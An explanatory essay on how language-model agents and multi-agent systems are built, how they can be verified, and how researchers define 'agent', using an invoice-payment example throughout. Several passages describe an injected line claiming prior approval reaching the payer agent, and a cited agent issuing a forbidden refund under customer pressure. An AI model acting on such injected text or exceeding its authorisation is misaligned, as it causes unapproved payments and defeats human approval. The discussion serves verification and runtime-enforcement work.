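# What counts as an agent in systems of many language-model agents, and why verification depends on the answer

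## What is inside a system of many language-model agents, and what does it mean to verify one?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. By itself it cannot send an email, query a database or pay a bill. Programmers connect it to ordinary software that carries out the actions specified in its output and adds the results to its input. A model running in this loop is a language-model agent. The scaffold is the software around the model: the prompts, memory, tools, permissions and the loop.

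Software agents are older than language models. They came into wide practical use in the 1990s, mostly as small programs whose rules a programmer had written out in full, and researchers learned to prove things about how such programs behave. Organisations are now starting to deploy language-model agents, sometimes several at once. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) gives invoice processing as one possible use. Verifying such a system means establishing that it meets a specification, a precise statement of what it must or must not do. The way to do this depends on what the system contains.

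### One turn of the loop

Suppose an agent's job is to pay a supplier's invoice. The scaffold first assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives for this call. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Its context is a list containing standing instructions, definitions of the available tools, a description of the local environment and the user's request. Each tool definition gives the tool's name, a description and the form of its arguments. The paying agent might have a tool named "pay invoice" that takes an invoice number and an amount.

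The model then generates text from this context. At each step it assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens and software picks one, usually with some randomness, so the same context can lead to different text on another run. The output is either a closing message or a tool call, which is a request for the scaffold to carry out an action. The request is only text in an agreed format. *How tool use works*, part of Anthropic's developer documentation for its Claude models, states, "The model never runs anything on its own." Ordinary code extracts the arguments, makes the transfer and packages the bank's reply as a result.

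The customer's own code runs most tools, but Anthropic's servers run a few, such as web search. The customer's software usually receives those calls only after they have finished, so a check in the customer's scaffold would come too late to block them.

Next the scaffold appends the call and its result to the context and sends it all back to the model, which starts a new turn. The loop ends when the model produces an answer instead of a tool call, or when something else stops it, such as a length limit. As Bolin explains, Codex keeps its requests stateless and resends the history each time. The model therefore works only from its trained weights and what the scaffold has just sent. The context window, which is the largest number of tokens a model can handle in one call, limits how much the scaffold can send. When a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items.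 A detail from early in the run, such as a clerk's note that an invoice looks odd, then survives only if the shorter list includes it.

*VReAct* (2026), a proposal for adding checks to such agents, lists four jobs that the common design leaves to one model and one prompt: choosing the overall strategy, choosing each action, formatting it, and judging whether the result is good enough. Nothing outside the loop can reject its output unless someone adds a check that does so.

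### From one loop to several

One set of model weights can serve many agents at once. Each running copy with its own context is an instance, and two instances of the same model may have quite different information in their contexts. To coordinate agents, developers commonly add an orchestrator, which assigns tasks and collects the results. The orchestrator may be a plain program or another language-model agent. In the Research system that Anthropic describes, it is a language-model agent, called the lead agent, that delegates tasks to subagents working in parallel.

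Reid and colleagues point out that the workers in this layout generally do not see the full task, so if the orchestrator divides the work badly, the mistake affects every worker downstream. They also warn that a system of individually safe agents is not necessarily safe, because a language-model agent typically treats another agent's flawed output as sound and bases its own work on it.

Agents can also exchange information without passing everything through an orchestrator. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes a message bus, where a router delivers each message to the agents that subscribe to its topic, and a shared store that all the agents read and write directly. The difference is slight for the receiving model, because either way the information arrives as more text in its context.

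Conventional code can handle the coordination between agents. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes an experimental feature for running a team of agents in Claude Code, the company's coding tool. A lead session starts teammates, each a separate instance with its own context window. They share a task list on which every task is pending, in progress or completed, and a file lock keeps two teammates from claiming the same task. Each agent has a mailbox, which is a file on disk. The software discards entries that break the message format, and a sender gets an error if the write fails. A programmer can read and analyse all of this code line by line, but the language model determines what the messages say and what a teammate does after reading one. The size of the team isn't fixed in advance either, because Claude Code may start teammates the user didn't ask for when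 the feature is on.

### An invoice system with one rule

The rest of the discussion uses the example of a company's invoice system, which has a reader, a checker and a payer. The reader extracts the supplier, invoice number and amount from each invoice as it arrives. The checker compares these with the company's orders and rejects invoices that do not match. The payer makes the bank transfer. A shared store holds the invoices, the messages between the three roles, and a record of approvals. A member of staff gives approval by pressing a button in the accounting software. The company's one rule is that no invoice above 1,000 is paid without a person's approval.

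To turn that sentence into a specification, someone has to state it as a condition on everything the system might do. One version is that, in every possible run, whenever an invoice for more than 1,000 is paid, a person has approved that same invoice at an earlier step. Unlike the English sentence, this version makes clear that an invoice for exactly 1,000 needs no approval and that an approval given after the payment does not count. But one rule covers little, since a system that never pays anybody satisfies it. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, therefore favours a measure that counts a task only if the agent both completed it correctly and kept to the safety property.

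A state of the system is everything about it at one moment that can affect what it does next, including which invoices are waiting, who has approved what, and which messages nobody has read yet. A run is a sequence of states with actions in between. The system meets the specification only if no run contains a forbidden payment.

### Testing, proof and enforcement

Testing means running the system on chosen cases and observing what it does. A sensible tester would try invoices for 999, 1,000 and 1,001, with and without approval. A failure proves that there is a fault, but a pass is weaker evidence, particularly where a model samples its output and may act differently on the same invoice tomorrow. If 300 independent runs on invoices typical of the real ones all followed the rule, that result would still be compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a failure rate of just under one in a hundred.

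Formal verification aims to cover every run of a system, including those nobody thought to try. It is a mathematical proof that all behaviours of a model of the system meet the specification, where "model" means a mathematical description, not a language model. In model checking, an algorithm examines every state the described system can reach. The weak point is the description, because the proof covers only what it includes. If it leaves out a second route to the bank, the company is still exposed through that route even though the proof is valid.

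Runtime enforcement checks each action as the system runs and blocks those that break a rule, without predicting what the system will do. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for writing such rules, each with a trigger, a condition and a response. In one example, which closely resembles the invoice rule, the trigger is a financial transaction, the condition is an amount over a threshold, and the response is to ask the user for confirmation. A run can continue after an action is blocked. In an example run from *Soteria* (2026), the model's output contained a tool call that skipped a required check. The guard blocked the call and returned an error listing the permitted actions, and the model's next calls followed the permitted route.

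Putting a rule in the prompt does not guarantee that an agent will follow it. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated shop where the prompt allowed refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card. A customer who had paid by credit card pressed for a refund to a PayPal account, and an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5, a leading model in late 2025, tried to issue it. When a separate check compared the requested account with the order record, the agent refused and passed the case to a human. Newer models may follow such instructions more reliably, but an instruction still works only through the model's output, while a check in code does not depend on the model to follow it.

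Developers also use "verifier" to mean a second language model that judges the first one's work. Anthropic includes this among its coordination patterns, and cautions that a verifier told only to check whether an output is good will approve it without proper scrutiny. Such a verifier can catch real errors, but its verdict is also generated text and proves nothing about other runs.

### Whether the rule is the right one

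Verification means checking that a system meets its specification. A proof that it does cannot show that the specification is the right one, which is a question for validation. For example, a supplier might split a delivery worth 1,200 into two invoices of 600. The payer could settle both without approval and still follow the rule, but the finance director would probably object. Or someone might approve an invoice for 1,100, and the supplier might then reissue it for 11,000 under the same number.

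An approval record doesn't always mean that someone reviewed the request. When a Claude Code teammate finishes a plan in planning mode, it sends the lead a request for approval, and according to Anthropic the software approves the plan on arrival, without the lead reviewing it. The teammate's later edits and commands still go through the usual permission prompts. An invoice system built this way would mark invoices as approved when no one had considered them. The company's rule therefore requires approval from a person, and a specification that checks only for an approval record would be wrong.

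Some evidence suggests that language models often get this step wrong when they write the specification. Dantas and colleagues report a benchmark in which models translated plain English into a formal notation for planning problems. About 96 per cent of the translations were well formed, but only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent had the same meaning as the English. These figures come from one benchmark, and the survey gives them its lowest rating for certainty, so current models could do much better. The danger does not depend on the exact number, because a checker that correctly verifies the wrong formula still reports success.

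### The same three agents, built twice

In the first build, the reader, checker and payer are small programs with hand-written rules. Suppliers submit invoices on an electronic form, and the reader copies the amount from a fixed field. The payer's only rule is to make the transfer if the checker has passed the invoice and either the amount is at most 1,000 or the store shows a person's approval. For a single invoice, the company's rule depends only on the invoice's stage (received, read, checked, rejected or paid), whether the amount is above 1,000, and whether a person has approved it. There are at most 20 combinations of these, few enough for a model checker to go through them all.

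In the second build, three instances of one language model fill the three roles. They have different prompts and different tools, and only the payer's scaffold includes the tool that moves money. Invoices arrive as emails and scanned documents. In the simplest version, the company's rule appears only as a sentence in the payer's prompt.

Suppose a supplier's email requesting 4,000 includes the line "already approved by your finance director". In the first build, that line cannot be passed to the payer because the form has no field for it, and the payer's rule would not use such a field anyway. In the second, the line enters the reader's context and may appear in the reader's message to the payer, and a transfer may or may not follow.

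The state of the second build is also far larger. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) treats the state of a language-model agent as its whole history of interaction so far. Kamath and colleagues give a fuller definition for one agent, which includes the model's current input and output, the pending tool call and its result, and whatever the tools store, such as the contents of a database. The invoice system's state includes all of this for each of its three agents, plus the shared store. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10 to the power 2,500 possible emails of just 500 tokens. Nearly all are gibberish that no supplier would send, but nobody has a list of the ones that matter. What anyone can still prove about such a build depends heavily on which parts the proof covers.

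People would describe either build as a system of three agents, but a verifier cannot work out from that description which parts to check. Papers also differ on what counts as an action. Dantas and colleagues define an agent's plan as a sequence of actions drawn from its set of tools, while *LLM-as-a-Verifier* counts any output as an action, including ordinary replies. If the reader's misleading summary reaches the payer as a plain reply, it is an action under the second definition but not the first.

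Sources draw the boundary of the agent in different places too. *VReAct* treats an agent as a language model in a control loop, whereas Bolin at one point uses "agent" for the harness, the software around the model. A verifier who treated the payer as just its harness could examine conventional code and check whether any payment call gets through without a recorded approval. A verifier who included the model would have to account for any text it might produce. Either might still leave out the bank connection. In Codex, the restrictions on file and network access cover the tool that runs shell commands but not tools from outside servers, which have to supply their own safeguards. If the payment tool came from such a server, a proof about the payer could leave out the part that moves the money.

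## Why do researchers not agree on what an agent is?

The disagreement is older than language models. In *Intelligent agents*, an early survey of the field, Wooldridge and Jennings (1995) repeat a remark by the computer scientist Carl Hewitt that the question "what is an agent?" embarrasses people who work on agents just as "what is intelligence?" embarrasses people who work on AI. In *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, Franklin and Graesser (1996) compared ten existing definitions and found no general agreement on what an agent was or how it differed from an ordinary program.

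They suspected that each author had started from a set of examples and worded a definition to fit them, and they admitted to doing the same. One of the ten definitions required action in the real world, which ruled out all software. Another covered only programs that hold dialogues, negotiate and coordinate the transfer of information.

The English word also has two senses. An agent may be anything that acts, or someone who acts for another person with permission, as an estate agent does. IBM used the second sense at the time, defining an agent as software that carries out operations for a user with some independence. Franklin and Graesser chose the first, since whoever acts for another person also acts. But an agent can act without permission. If a fraudster's email tricks the payer in the invoice system into making a transfer, the payer has acted, but beyond what the company authorised.

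### Definitions from the 1990s

Wooldridge and Jennings distinguish a weak notion of an agent, which they thought fairly uncontroversial, from a stronger one. The weak notion covers hardware or software with four properties:

- Autonomy: it works without direct intervention by people or other systems, and has some control over its own actions and internal state.
- Social ability: it interacts with other agents, and possibly with people, through some kind of communication language.
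- Reactivity: it perceives its environment and responds in good time when something changes.
- Proactiveness: it takes the initiative in pursuit of goals as well as responding to events.

The strong notion also requires designers to think of the system, or build it, in terms that people normally apply to one another, such as knowledge, belief, intention and obligation. A BDI agent meets this condition because its beliefs, desires and intentions are explicit data structures. A verifier can therefore look up what the agent "believes" about an invoice and trace which rule uses that belief. A language-model agent may write that it believes the invoice is approved, but no fixed rule connects that sentence to its next tool call.

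Franklin and Graesser wanted a definition that would separate agents from other programs. They define an agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time, pursues its own agenda, and can affect what it later senses by acting. The agenda counts as the agent's own even if a designer put the goals there. A payroll program does not qualify because its output does not normally affect its later input, and because it runs once and then waits for someone to start it again. A spell checker that someone runs on a finished document does not qualify for the same reasons, but one that watches a person type and corrects mistakes as they appear might well qualify.

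### Agents as a way of describing a system

Other writers have never wanted a sharp boundary. Russell and Norvig, in a textbook chapter also called *Intelligent Agents*, apply the word to anything that one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. For software, receiving keystrokes or network packets can count as sensing, and writing a file can count as acting. Franklin and Graesser objected that every program is an agent if any input counts as sensing and any output as acting.

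Russell and Norvig largely accept this. They point out that one could view a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display "4" after someone enters "2 + 2 =", though this would hardly help anyone understand the calculator. They mean the concept as a tool for analysing systems, not for dividing the world into agents and non-agents. Russell and Norvig could therefore know all the same facts about a program as Franklin and Graesser and still disagree with them about whether it is an agent, because the two pairs use the word for different purposes.

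Wooldridge and Jennings take a related view when they turn from listing properties to theory. They draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who observed that people often predict a system's behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires to it. On this account, a system is an agent if its simplest consistent description is in terms of beliefs and desires. In an example they take from the computer scientist Yoav Shoham, someone could treat a light switch as a cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes people want current. This description is coherent but unhelpful, because people already have a simpler mechanical explanation.

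This makes the answer depend partly on what the observer knows. A language model is a good candidate for such a description because its developers have the exact weights but generally cannot tell from them why the model requested a particular payment. "It took the email as proof of approval" may be the best short explanation available. That explanation can help someone investigate one bad payment, but it doesn't give a verifier a rule to check across all runs.

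What counts as an agent also depends on what the description is for. *Agents Situated in Environments*, a section of another AI textbook, treats whether an agent has purposes as a modelling assumption. A model of a drug-sniffing dog may need to include what the dog is trying to do, while other applications can treat a dog as part of the surroundings.

Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions, has its own definition of "agent". Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* defines the agent as the learner and decision maker, and the environment as everything outside it. Anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily belongs to the environment, so a robot's motors and sensors usually fall outside the agent, as do a person's muscles. The boundary also depends on the task. A driver's actions could be muscle twitches, movements of the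 pedals and wheel, forces at the tyres, or choices of where to go, and Sutton and Barto leave it as an exercise whether any of these is the right level.

Writers still use this definition for current systems. ICLR Blogposts' *Key Definitions* (2026) quotes it for agents that operate a computer, and counts the operating system, browser and applications as part of the environment. By this definition, the payer in the invoice system is little more than the part that chooses the next action, and the payment tool, the bank and the approval record are outside it.

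### What developers mean by the word

Companies that sell language models needed a word for what their customers were building, but the customers used "agent" inconsistently. *Building effective agents* (Anthropic, 2024) reports that some meant fully autonomous systems that run for long periods, while others meant programs that follow a set procedure. Anthropic calls all of these "agentic systems" and divides them into workflows, in which prewritten code determines the path through the model calls and tools, and agents, in which the model directs its own process and tool use as it goes.

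*What is an agent?*, also from 2024, is a post by LangChain, a company that makes tools for building such systems. It defines an agent as a system that uses a language model to decide the control flow of an application, meaning the order in which its steps run. The post concedes that this definition includes a program in which a model picks one of two paths, though few people would call that an agent. In the invoice system, such a router could be one model call that reads an invoice and answers "pay" or "send to a clerk", with ordinary code doing the rest. By Anthropic's wording, this is still a workflow because the programmer wrote both paths.

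Simon Willison, a software developer, asked people on Twitter to define an agent and received 211 definitions, which a language model sorted into 13 groups. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, Willison (2025) settled on the definition that a language-model agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The goal implies a stopping condition. He considered adding that a user must set the goal, but decided against it because in some systems another model sets it. He also does not require a separate memory, since the record of earlier tool calls already serves as short-term memory.

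By September 2025, Willison thought engineers had converged on a definition of "agent". Nine months earlier, in *Building effective agents*, a short note on Anthropic's post, he had complained that most people who used the word assumed everyone else shared their definition. His evidence for the change was that he could now use the word in conversation without explaining it. This is useful evidence, since he is well placed to notice, but it is not a survey. He also limited the claim to people who build these systems. Business customers, he said, often mean a replacement for a member of staff. He found several meanings even within OpenAI: the chief executive used the word for systems that do work independently, a product called "ChatGPT agent" operates a web browser, and a software library uses a meaning much closer to Willison's own.

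Less than a year later, in *What is an AI agent?*, Ou (2026) repeated LangChain's definition and wrote that the meaning still depends on whom one asks. Vendors apply the word to chatbots, researchers to autonomous systems, and engineering teams to almost any automated system they have deployed. Ou also describes an agent as a model running in a loop with tools, which fits Willison's narrower claim fairly well. But LangChain's formal definition still includes a router with no loop, so groups of engineers who agree on the typical case may disagree about a simpler one.

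### Grading systems instead of sorting them

Several writers treat being an agent as a matter of degree. *Practices for governing agentic AI systems* (Shavit and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) grades a system by how well it can adapt to achieve complex goals in complex environments with little direct supervision. *Harms from increasingly agentic algorithmic systems* (Chan and colleagues, 2023) considers whether the system can reach a goal without being told how, whether it affects the world without a person in between, whether it pursues goals, and how far ahead it plans. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) uses the system's autonomy, its power to affect its environment, the complexity of its goals, and the range of its tasks.

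Ou offers a six-level scale based on whether code or the model decides three things: the output of each step, which step comes next, and which steps are available. The levels, from lowest to highest, are ordinary hand-written logic, a single model call, a fixed chain of calls, a router, a system that can loop until it decides to finish, and a system that builds its own tools and remembers them for later. Ou compares this with the numbered levels for self-driving cars, and notes that the AI industry has not agreed on a scale of its own. LangChain, which sells specialised tooling, also argues that systems higher on the scale need more of it, which is plausible.

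A scale is a sensible way to decide how much supervision a system needs. It is less useful for deciding whether a rule for agents applies to a given program, because that also requires knowing where on the scale the rule starts.

Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, tries to define both a boundary and a scale for agency. To count as an agent, a system must first change its environment in meaningful, lasting and observable ways. It must also pursue objectives through planning over several steps, and adapt its goals to the environment. Finally, it must keep an up-to-date representation of its environment that influences its decisions and persists between interactions.

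Bent then rates a system that passes as threshold, intermediate or advanced on each of five dimensions: interaction with the environment, complexity of goals, coherence over time, learning, and autonomy. Bent rates a standard robot vacuum cleaner as threshold for interaction and goals, and as intermediate for coherence and autonomy because it stores maps and returns to the charger by itself. A personal assistant that remembers preferences, keeps a calendar and books travel is intermediate on every dimension except learning, where it is threshold. These ratings are illustrative, and Bent did not test either system.

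#### Whether the requirements are circular

Bent uses "agenticness" for the degree to which a system has the characteristics people commonly associate with agents. This definition seems circular, because a reader must already know which systems people call agents. The three requirements avoid this problem because one can state each of them without using the word "agent".

The circularity returns when Bent applies these criteria. A language model with tools may qualify as an agent if its effect on the environment is "genuine" and its pursuit of goals goes beyond "simple pattern matching". Many recommendation systems fail because they lack "true" goal-directed behaviour. But Bent gives no test for "true" goal-directed behaviour, so whether readers see planning or pattern matching in a system's output will probably depend on whether they already regard it as an agent.

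Bent also applies the boundary unevenly. Bent excludes older expert systems, which answer questions from a fixed store of rules, partly because they cannot learn. But learning is not one of the three requirements, and Bent counts the vacuum cleaner as an agent while saying that it cannot improve with experience. Bent's other reason, that expert systems do not interact with an environment, can still justify the exclusion. The requirements also omit autonomy, although Bent cites a 1999 textbook's claim that autonomy was the only property researchers generally agreed on.

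#### How someone might measure them

Bent acknowledges that the field lacks quantitative measures for these thresholds, though some rough tests are easy to imagine. An investigator could measure the effect on the environment by comparing files, accounts and other records after runs with and without the system. This would work well for the payer, since a bank transfer leaves a clear trace. It would work less well for a chatbot, which Bent excludes, because a reply that persuades someone to cancel an order also changes the world. The test needs a rule about whether to count effects that occur through a person's actions.

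To test for goals, the investigator could block the system's usual method and see whether it finds another way to reach the same end. For example, if the order database is down, the checker might look for the order in the email archive. But a conventional program with a backup method written into it would also pass. A better test would use obstacles that the designers had not foreseen, but the result would then depend on which obstacles the investigator chose, and Bent sets no pass mark.

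State awareness looks like the easiest to test, since one can erase the stored history and check whether the next action changes. The result depends on what counts as part of the agent, so an investigator has to decide that before testing. The model alone would fail Bent's requirement because it keeps nothing between calls, while the model with a scaffold that resends the history would pass.

### Five definitions applied to five cases

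The differences are easier to see when the definitions are applied to the same five examples. A thermostat switches a heater on and off around a set temperature. A chatbot with no tools receives one question and gives one answer. A fixed workflow sends each invoice through two model calls, one to extract the amount and one to compare it with the order, and then code makes the payment. A tool-using loop is a language-model agent that chooses its own tool calls until it has finished a task. A Smallville character lives in a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023, where language models drive characters who remember events, plan their days and talk to their neighbours.

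Franklin and Graesser judged the thermostat themselves, and Bent judged simple chatbots, models with tools and the Smallville characters. The other verdicts come from applying the wording of each definition.

| Case | Russell and Norvig | Wooldridge and Jennings (weak notion) | Franklin and Graesser | Willison | Bent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Chatbot answering once | Yes | No | No | No | No |
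| Fixed workflow | Yes | No | No | No | Unclear |
| Tool-using loop | Yes | Yes, if ordinary English counts as a communication language | Yes | Yes | Depends on the build |
| Smallville character | Yes | Yes, on the same condition | Yes | Unclear | Yes |

The thermostat meets Franklin and Graesser's definition because it senses the temperature, acts on it and then senses the result. It fails the weak notion mainly because it lacks social ability, but Wooldridge has not always required that. *COMP310 Chapter 2*, a set of course slides by Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne (2013), lists the thermostat as an agent, though an uninteresting one because its decisions are trivial. Bent requires planning over several steps, which excludes the thermostat. Willison's "no" is less significant than the others because he is defining only agents that use a language model.

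The chatbot takes in text and puts out text, which is enough to make it an agent under Russell and Norvig's definition. It falls short of Franklin and Graesser's definition because its single answer doesn't affect anything it receives later. If the user writes back, the answer has helped shape the next input, and the chatbot comes much closer to meeting that definition, even though the model hasn't changed.

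The workflow and the tool-using loop may contain the same model and make the same payment. Willison and Anthropic distinguish them by who chooses the next step. Franklin and Graesser would probably group the workflow with the payroll program, since it processes an invoice and stops. It is unclear whether the workflow is an agent under Bent's framework. The workflow has a lasting effect on a bank account, but a programmer did the planning. But Bent counts a factory robot arm that picks up particular parts from fixed places as an agent, and it isn't obvious that the arm plans any more than the workflow does.

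The tool-using loop has the widest support of the five. Bent is unsure about it only because the answer depends on whether the particular system keeps track of its environment and pursues goals. It is less clear whether Smallville's characters use tools. The model describes in words what a character does next, and the game software turns the description into movement. That could be called a tool call or simply a line in a simulation. Willison's definition also seems to require a task whose completion ends the loop, and a Smallville character has no single task of that kind.

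### Whether the disagreement does any harm

Wooldridge and Jennings wrote that if people were building useful applications, it hardly mattered that they disagreed about details of terminology. But they also feared that "agent" might become a "noise" term, which people would misuse until it confused the research community.

Bent thinks this has happened, and gives the example of two papers from the same 2024 AI conference, both with "agent" in their central claim. One connects several language models in a hierarchy to make medical decisions, and the other uses reinforcement learning to train agents for games such as hide and seek. Bent argues that benchmarks have a similar problem, because each one tests whatever its creators assumed an agent to be, so results from different benchmarks may not concern the same kind of system. These examples show that usage varies, but Bent gives no case where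 the variation caused a failed replication or a bad law, so the size of the harm is still a matter of judgement.

Botti (2025), in *Agentic AI and Multiagentic*, argues that "agentic AI" is mostly a new label for the intelligent agents of the 1990s, and that people who learn only the new label will miss decades of work on coordination, negotiation, trust and communication standards. He criticizes, for example, an IBM article that presents agentic AI as a framework and AI agents as its building blocks. IBM's example is a smart home in which software coordinates a thermostat, lights and appliances to save energy, and Botti replies that researchers have long called this a multi-agent system. He grants that language models add a real capability, because they can break down an instruction that nobody anticipated, whereas earlier BDI agents worked from a fixed library of plans.

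Botti makes a good point about lost knowledge, and the work on verifying small software agents is an example. He is less convincing when he says that the field has long had clear definitions. He credits Wooldridge and Jennings with a definition based on flexible and autonomous action in an environment, but the passage in which they define an agent is worded differently. He also lists social ability among the properties that distinguish an agent from a mere program, then shortly afterwards gives a thermostat as a simple example of an agent. A newcomer who followed his advice to use the established term would still have to choose between several established meanings.

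A proof about the invoice system does not need the word "agent". If the system's description sets out its components and what each can do, the result holds whatever those components are called. The risk comes when people state a rule or a promise in terms of agents. Suppose the company announces that none of its agents can pay more than 1,000 without a person's approval. Under Anthropic's distinction, the fixed workflow is not an agent, so it could pay 5,000 without approval and the announcement would still be true. The finance director would reasonably have understood the announcement to cover anything that can move money.

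### What official texts define

Bent worries that policymakers will adopt obsolete or incomplete definitions, and cites an advocacy group's proposal that has already appeared in writing on public policy. The proposal has a separate measure for each of the two old senses of "agent": how capable a system is of reaching complex goals with little supervision, and how far the user has actually authorised it to act as a representative.

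The main legal definition in Europe, in the text of the EU AI Act adopted in 2024, covers "AI systems" and does not use the word "agent". It defines AI systems as machine-based systems that operate with varying levels of autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and infer from their input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions that can influence physical or virtual environments. According to the Act's introductory recitals, the definition should not cover systems that only follow rules written entirely by people. The first build of the invoice system uses hand-written rules, so it would probably fall outside the definition. The fixed workflow and the build with three language models would fall inside it, because both rely on language models.

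In the United States, the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary framework published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 2023, also starts from the AI system. It defines this as an engineered or machine-based system that, for a given set of objectives, generates outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. Unlike the EU's definition, it does not require the system to infer how to produce those outputs, so even the hand-written payer could arguably count as an AI system.

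## When do several language-model calls make a multi-agent system?

The second build of the invoice system runs three instances of one language model with different prompts and tools. Its developers could describe the same code as a team of three agents or as one program that calls a model in three places. Researchers disagree about when "team" is more than a choice of words. The distinction matters for verification because agents that remember different things, or answer to different owners, can fail in ways that a program with three subroutines cannot.

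### Objections from the older field

Research on multi-agent systems goes back to the 1980s, and some researchers in the field think that many systems of language-model agents should not be called multi-agent systems. La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) argue this in *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. One of them, Michael Wooldridge, co-wrote the 1995 survey *Intelligent agents*. They object that language-model agents lack social behaviour, that researchers design environments around language models, that the agents coordinate and communicate poorly, and that few researchers measure the emergent behaviour they claim to see.

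They accept that a language model reacts to its input and can take the initiative, but say it lacks the social ability to work out what other agents want, negotiate with them and enlist their help. Developers train a model to answer users, not to deal with other models, and then script the cooperation through prompts or an orchestrator. Gürcan and Challenger (2026) add in *LLM-enabled Social Agents* that a role label such as "caregiver" is too abstract to specify how an agent should settle trade-offs or stay consistent between conversations. Their paper is conceptual and includes no experiment.

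La Malfa and colleagues did no survey of their own on this point. They rely partly on tests in which earlier models did badly at inferring what someone else believes, though newer models may do better. They also cite Cemri and colleagues (2025), who sorted the failures of multi-agent systems into 14 types in three groups: faulty specifications, misalignment between agents, and failures of verification. Misalignment accounted for 37 per cent of the failures. That figure is now mainly of historical interest because the systems used older models. It is also a share of failures, so we cannot tell from it how often teams fail or whether a single agent would have done better.

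La Malfa and colleagues criticise current environments for assuming that every agent is a language model that reads and writes text, whereas older research made few assumptions about what kind of agent would enter an environment. They categorised 112 papers by features such as how much each agent can see and whether an action always has the same result. Most environments were deterministic and partly hidden from the agents, and the vast majority used text. All 112 papers came from the "Benchmark & Evaluation" category of one public reading list, covering 2023 to April 2025. The counts are therefore decent evidence about benchmarks but weaker evidence about deployed systems, since people who build benchmarks have their own reasons to prefer text and repeatable results.

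The paper also claims that no environment containing language models can be fully deterministic, because the models are not. A verifier does better to treat the models separately from their environment. The company's accounting software may respond identically to identical requests even if nobody can predict which requests the payer will send. A proof about that software can then hold whatever the payer does.

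The complaint about coordination concerns asynchronous agents, which work at their own pace and may receive a message while busy with something else. If the reader sends a second invoice before the checker has finished the first, the system needs a rule for storing it or making the reader wait. La Malfa and colleagues found 22 works that explicitly model or discuss such interaction, and mention for comparison a reading list of more than 1,400 papers. The two figures don't give a rate, because 1,400 is the length of someone else's list and not the number of papers they screened. They also seem to have counted generously, since the 22 include a debate method in which the models answer in rounds. Their count supports the claim that asynchronous designs were uncommon in research up to 2025. Products have become slightly more asynchronous since then. For example, the experimental teams in Claude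 Code pass messages between agents that are working at the same time.

The agents also mostly communicate in ordinary language, which is ambiguous. Dignum and Dignum (2025), in *Agentifying Agentic AI*, give the example of someone who wants to avoid a visitor and has a software agent ask the host's agent when the visitor will arrive. The host's agent should answer only if it can look up the time, because asking the visitor and explaining why would be embarrassing. Older agent languages have different message types for "tell me if you know" and "find out and tell me", but a language model might take a plain English question either way.

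### The dispute over emergence

A group shows emergent behaviour when interaction among its members produces properties that none of them has alone. La Malfa and colleagues examined more than 60 papers that mention emergent behaviour in language-model systems and found that only a few defined clear metrics for it. In most, researchers ran the system and then described the most notable behaviour. La Malfa and colleagues' examples include the Smallville simulation and a Minecraft simulation whose creators claimed milestones towards an AI civilisation.

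They drew the papers from Google Scholar, Scopus and another public reading list, but they don't give an exact count of those with clear metrics, so the evidence supports "measurement is rare" but not a percentage. The underlying worry is still sound. If characters in a simulated town greet one another politely, that may only reflect the model's training text, and each character might have been just as polite outside the town.

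La Malfa and colleagues also set out the opposing view, that language-model researchers can perhaps recognise emergent behaviour largely by observation, as biologists do with flocking birds and economists do with market crashes. Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm*, treat emergent behaviour as a proper object of study. They agree that the models' weights stay fixed while the agents interact, so no agent learns a new behaviour in that sense, but argue that the group can still do something new. They cite an experiment by Ashery and colleagues (2025) in which agents with no individual bias developed a collective one.

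That experiment is close to what the critics ask for, because it compares the same property in the individuals and in the group. At least some claims of emergence are therefore testable. The result does not support claims based on a striking demonstration where nobody checked what the agents do alone.

### A test based on what each agent remembers

Unlike these complaints, *What makes multi-agent LLM systems multi-agent?* (Goldberg, 2024) offers a simple way to sort systems. Yoav Goldberg, a researcher in natural language processing, starts with a program that answers questions about a topic by calling a "retrieval agent", a "relevance agent" and a "summarization agent". The program would work the same way if the programmer renamed them as tools of a single agent. He concludes that having several components called agents is not enough to make a system multi-agent.

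His minimal condition is that at least some of the agents have a private state that persists between calls and affects what they do. A state is private if the other agents cannot observe it. For example, a coding agent might repeatedly show its work to a verifying agent. The pair is a multi-agent system if the verifying agent remembers its earlier comments and checks whether the coding agent dealt with them. If it starts afresh each time, it is just a function that the coding agent calls.

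He does not require different models, prompts, tools or personas, separate goals, or parallel execution. He calls asynchronous operation a more advanced case, which he thinks would be much harder to reproduce with a single agent. La Malfa and colleagues are stricter, holding that a system counts as multi-agent only if every agent and environment is natively asynchronous.

In majority voting, a program asks a model the same question several times and takes the most common answer. No run sees or remembers another, so under Goldberg's test this is clearly an ensemble, not a multi-agent system.

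A role-play pipeline might pass a piece of software from a "designer" to a "programmer" to a "tester". If the program calls each role once, nothing has to persist, and Goldberg would call the system "multi-role". Two roles that talk for many turns are harder to classify. Each keeps a growing history, but if both can see the whole conversation, only their original instructions are private, and those never change. In that case, the roles probably fail the test too.

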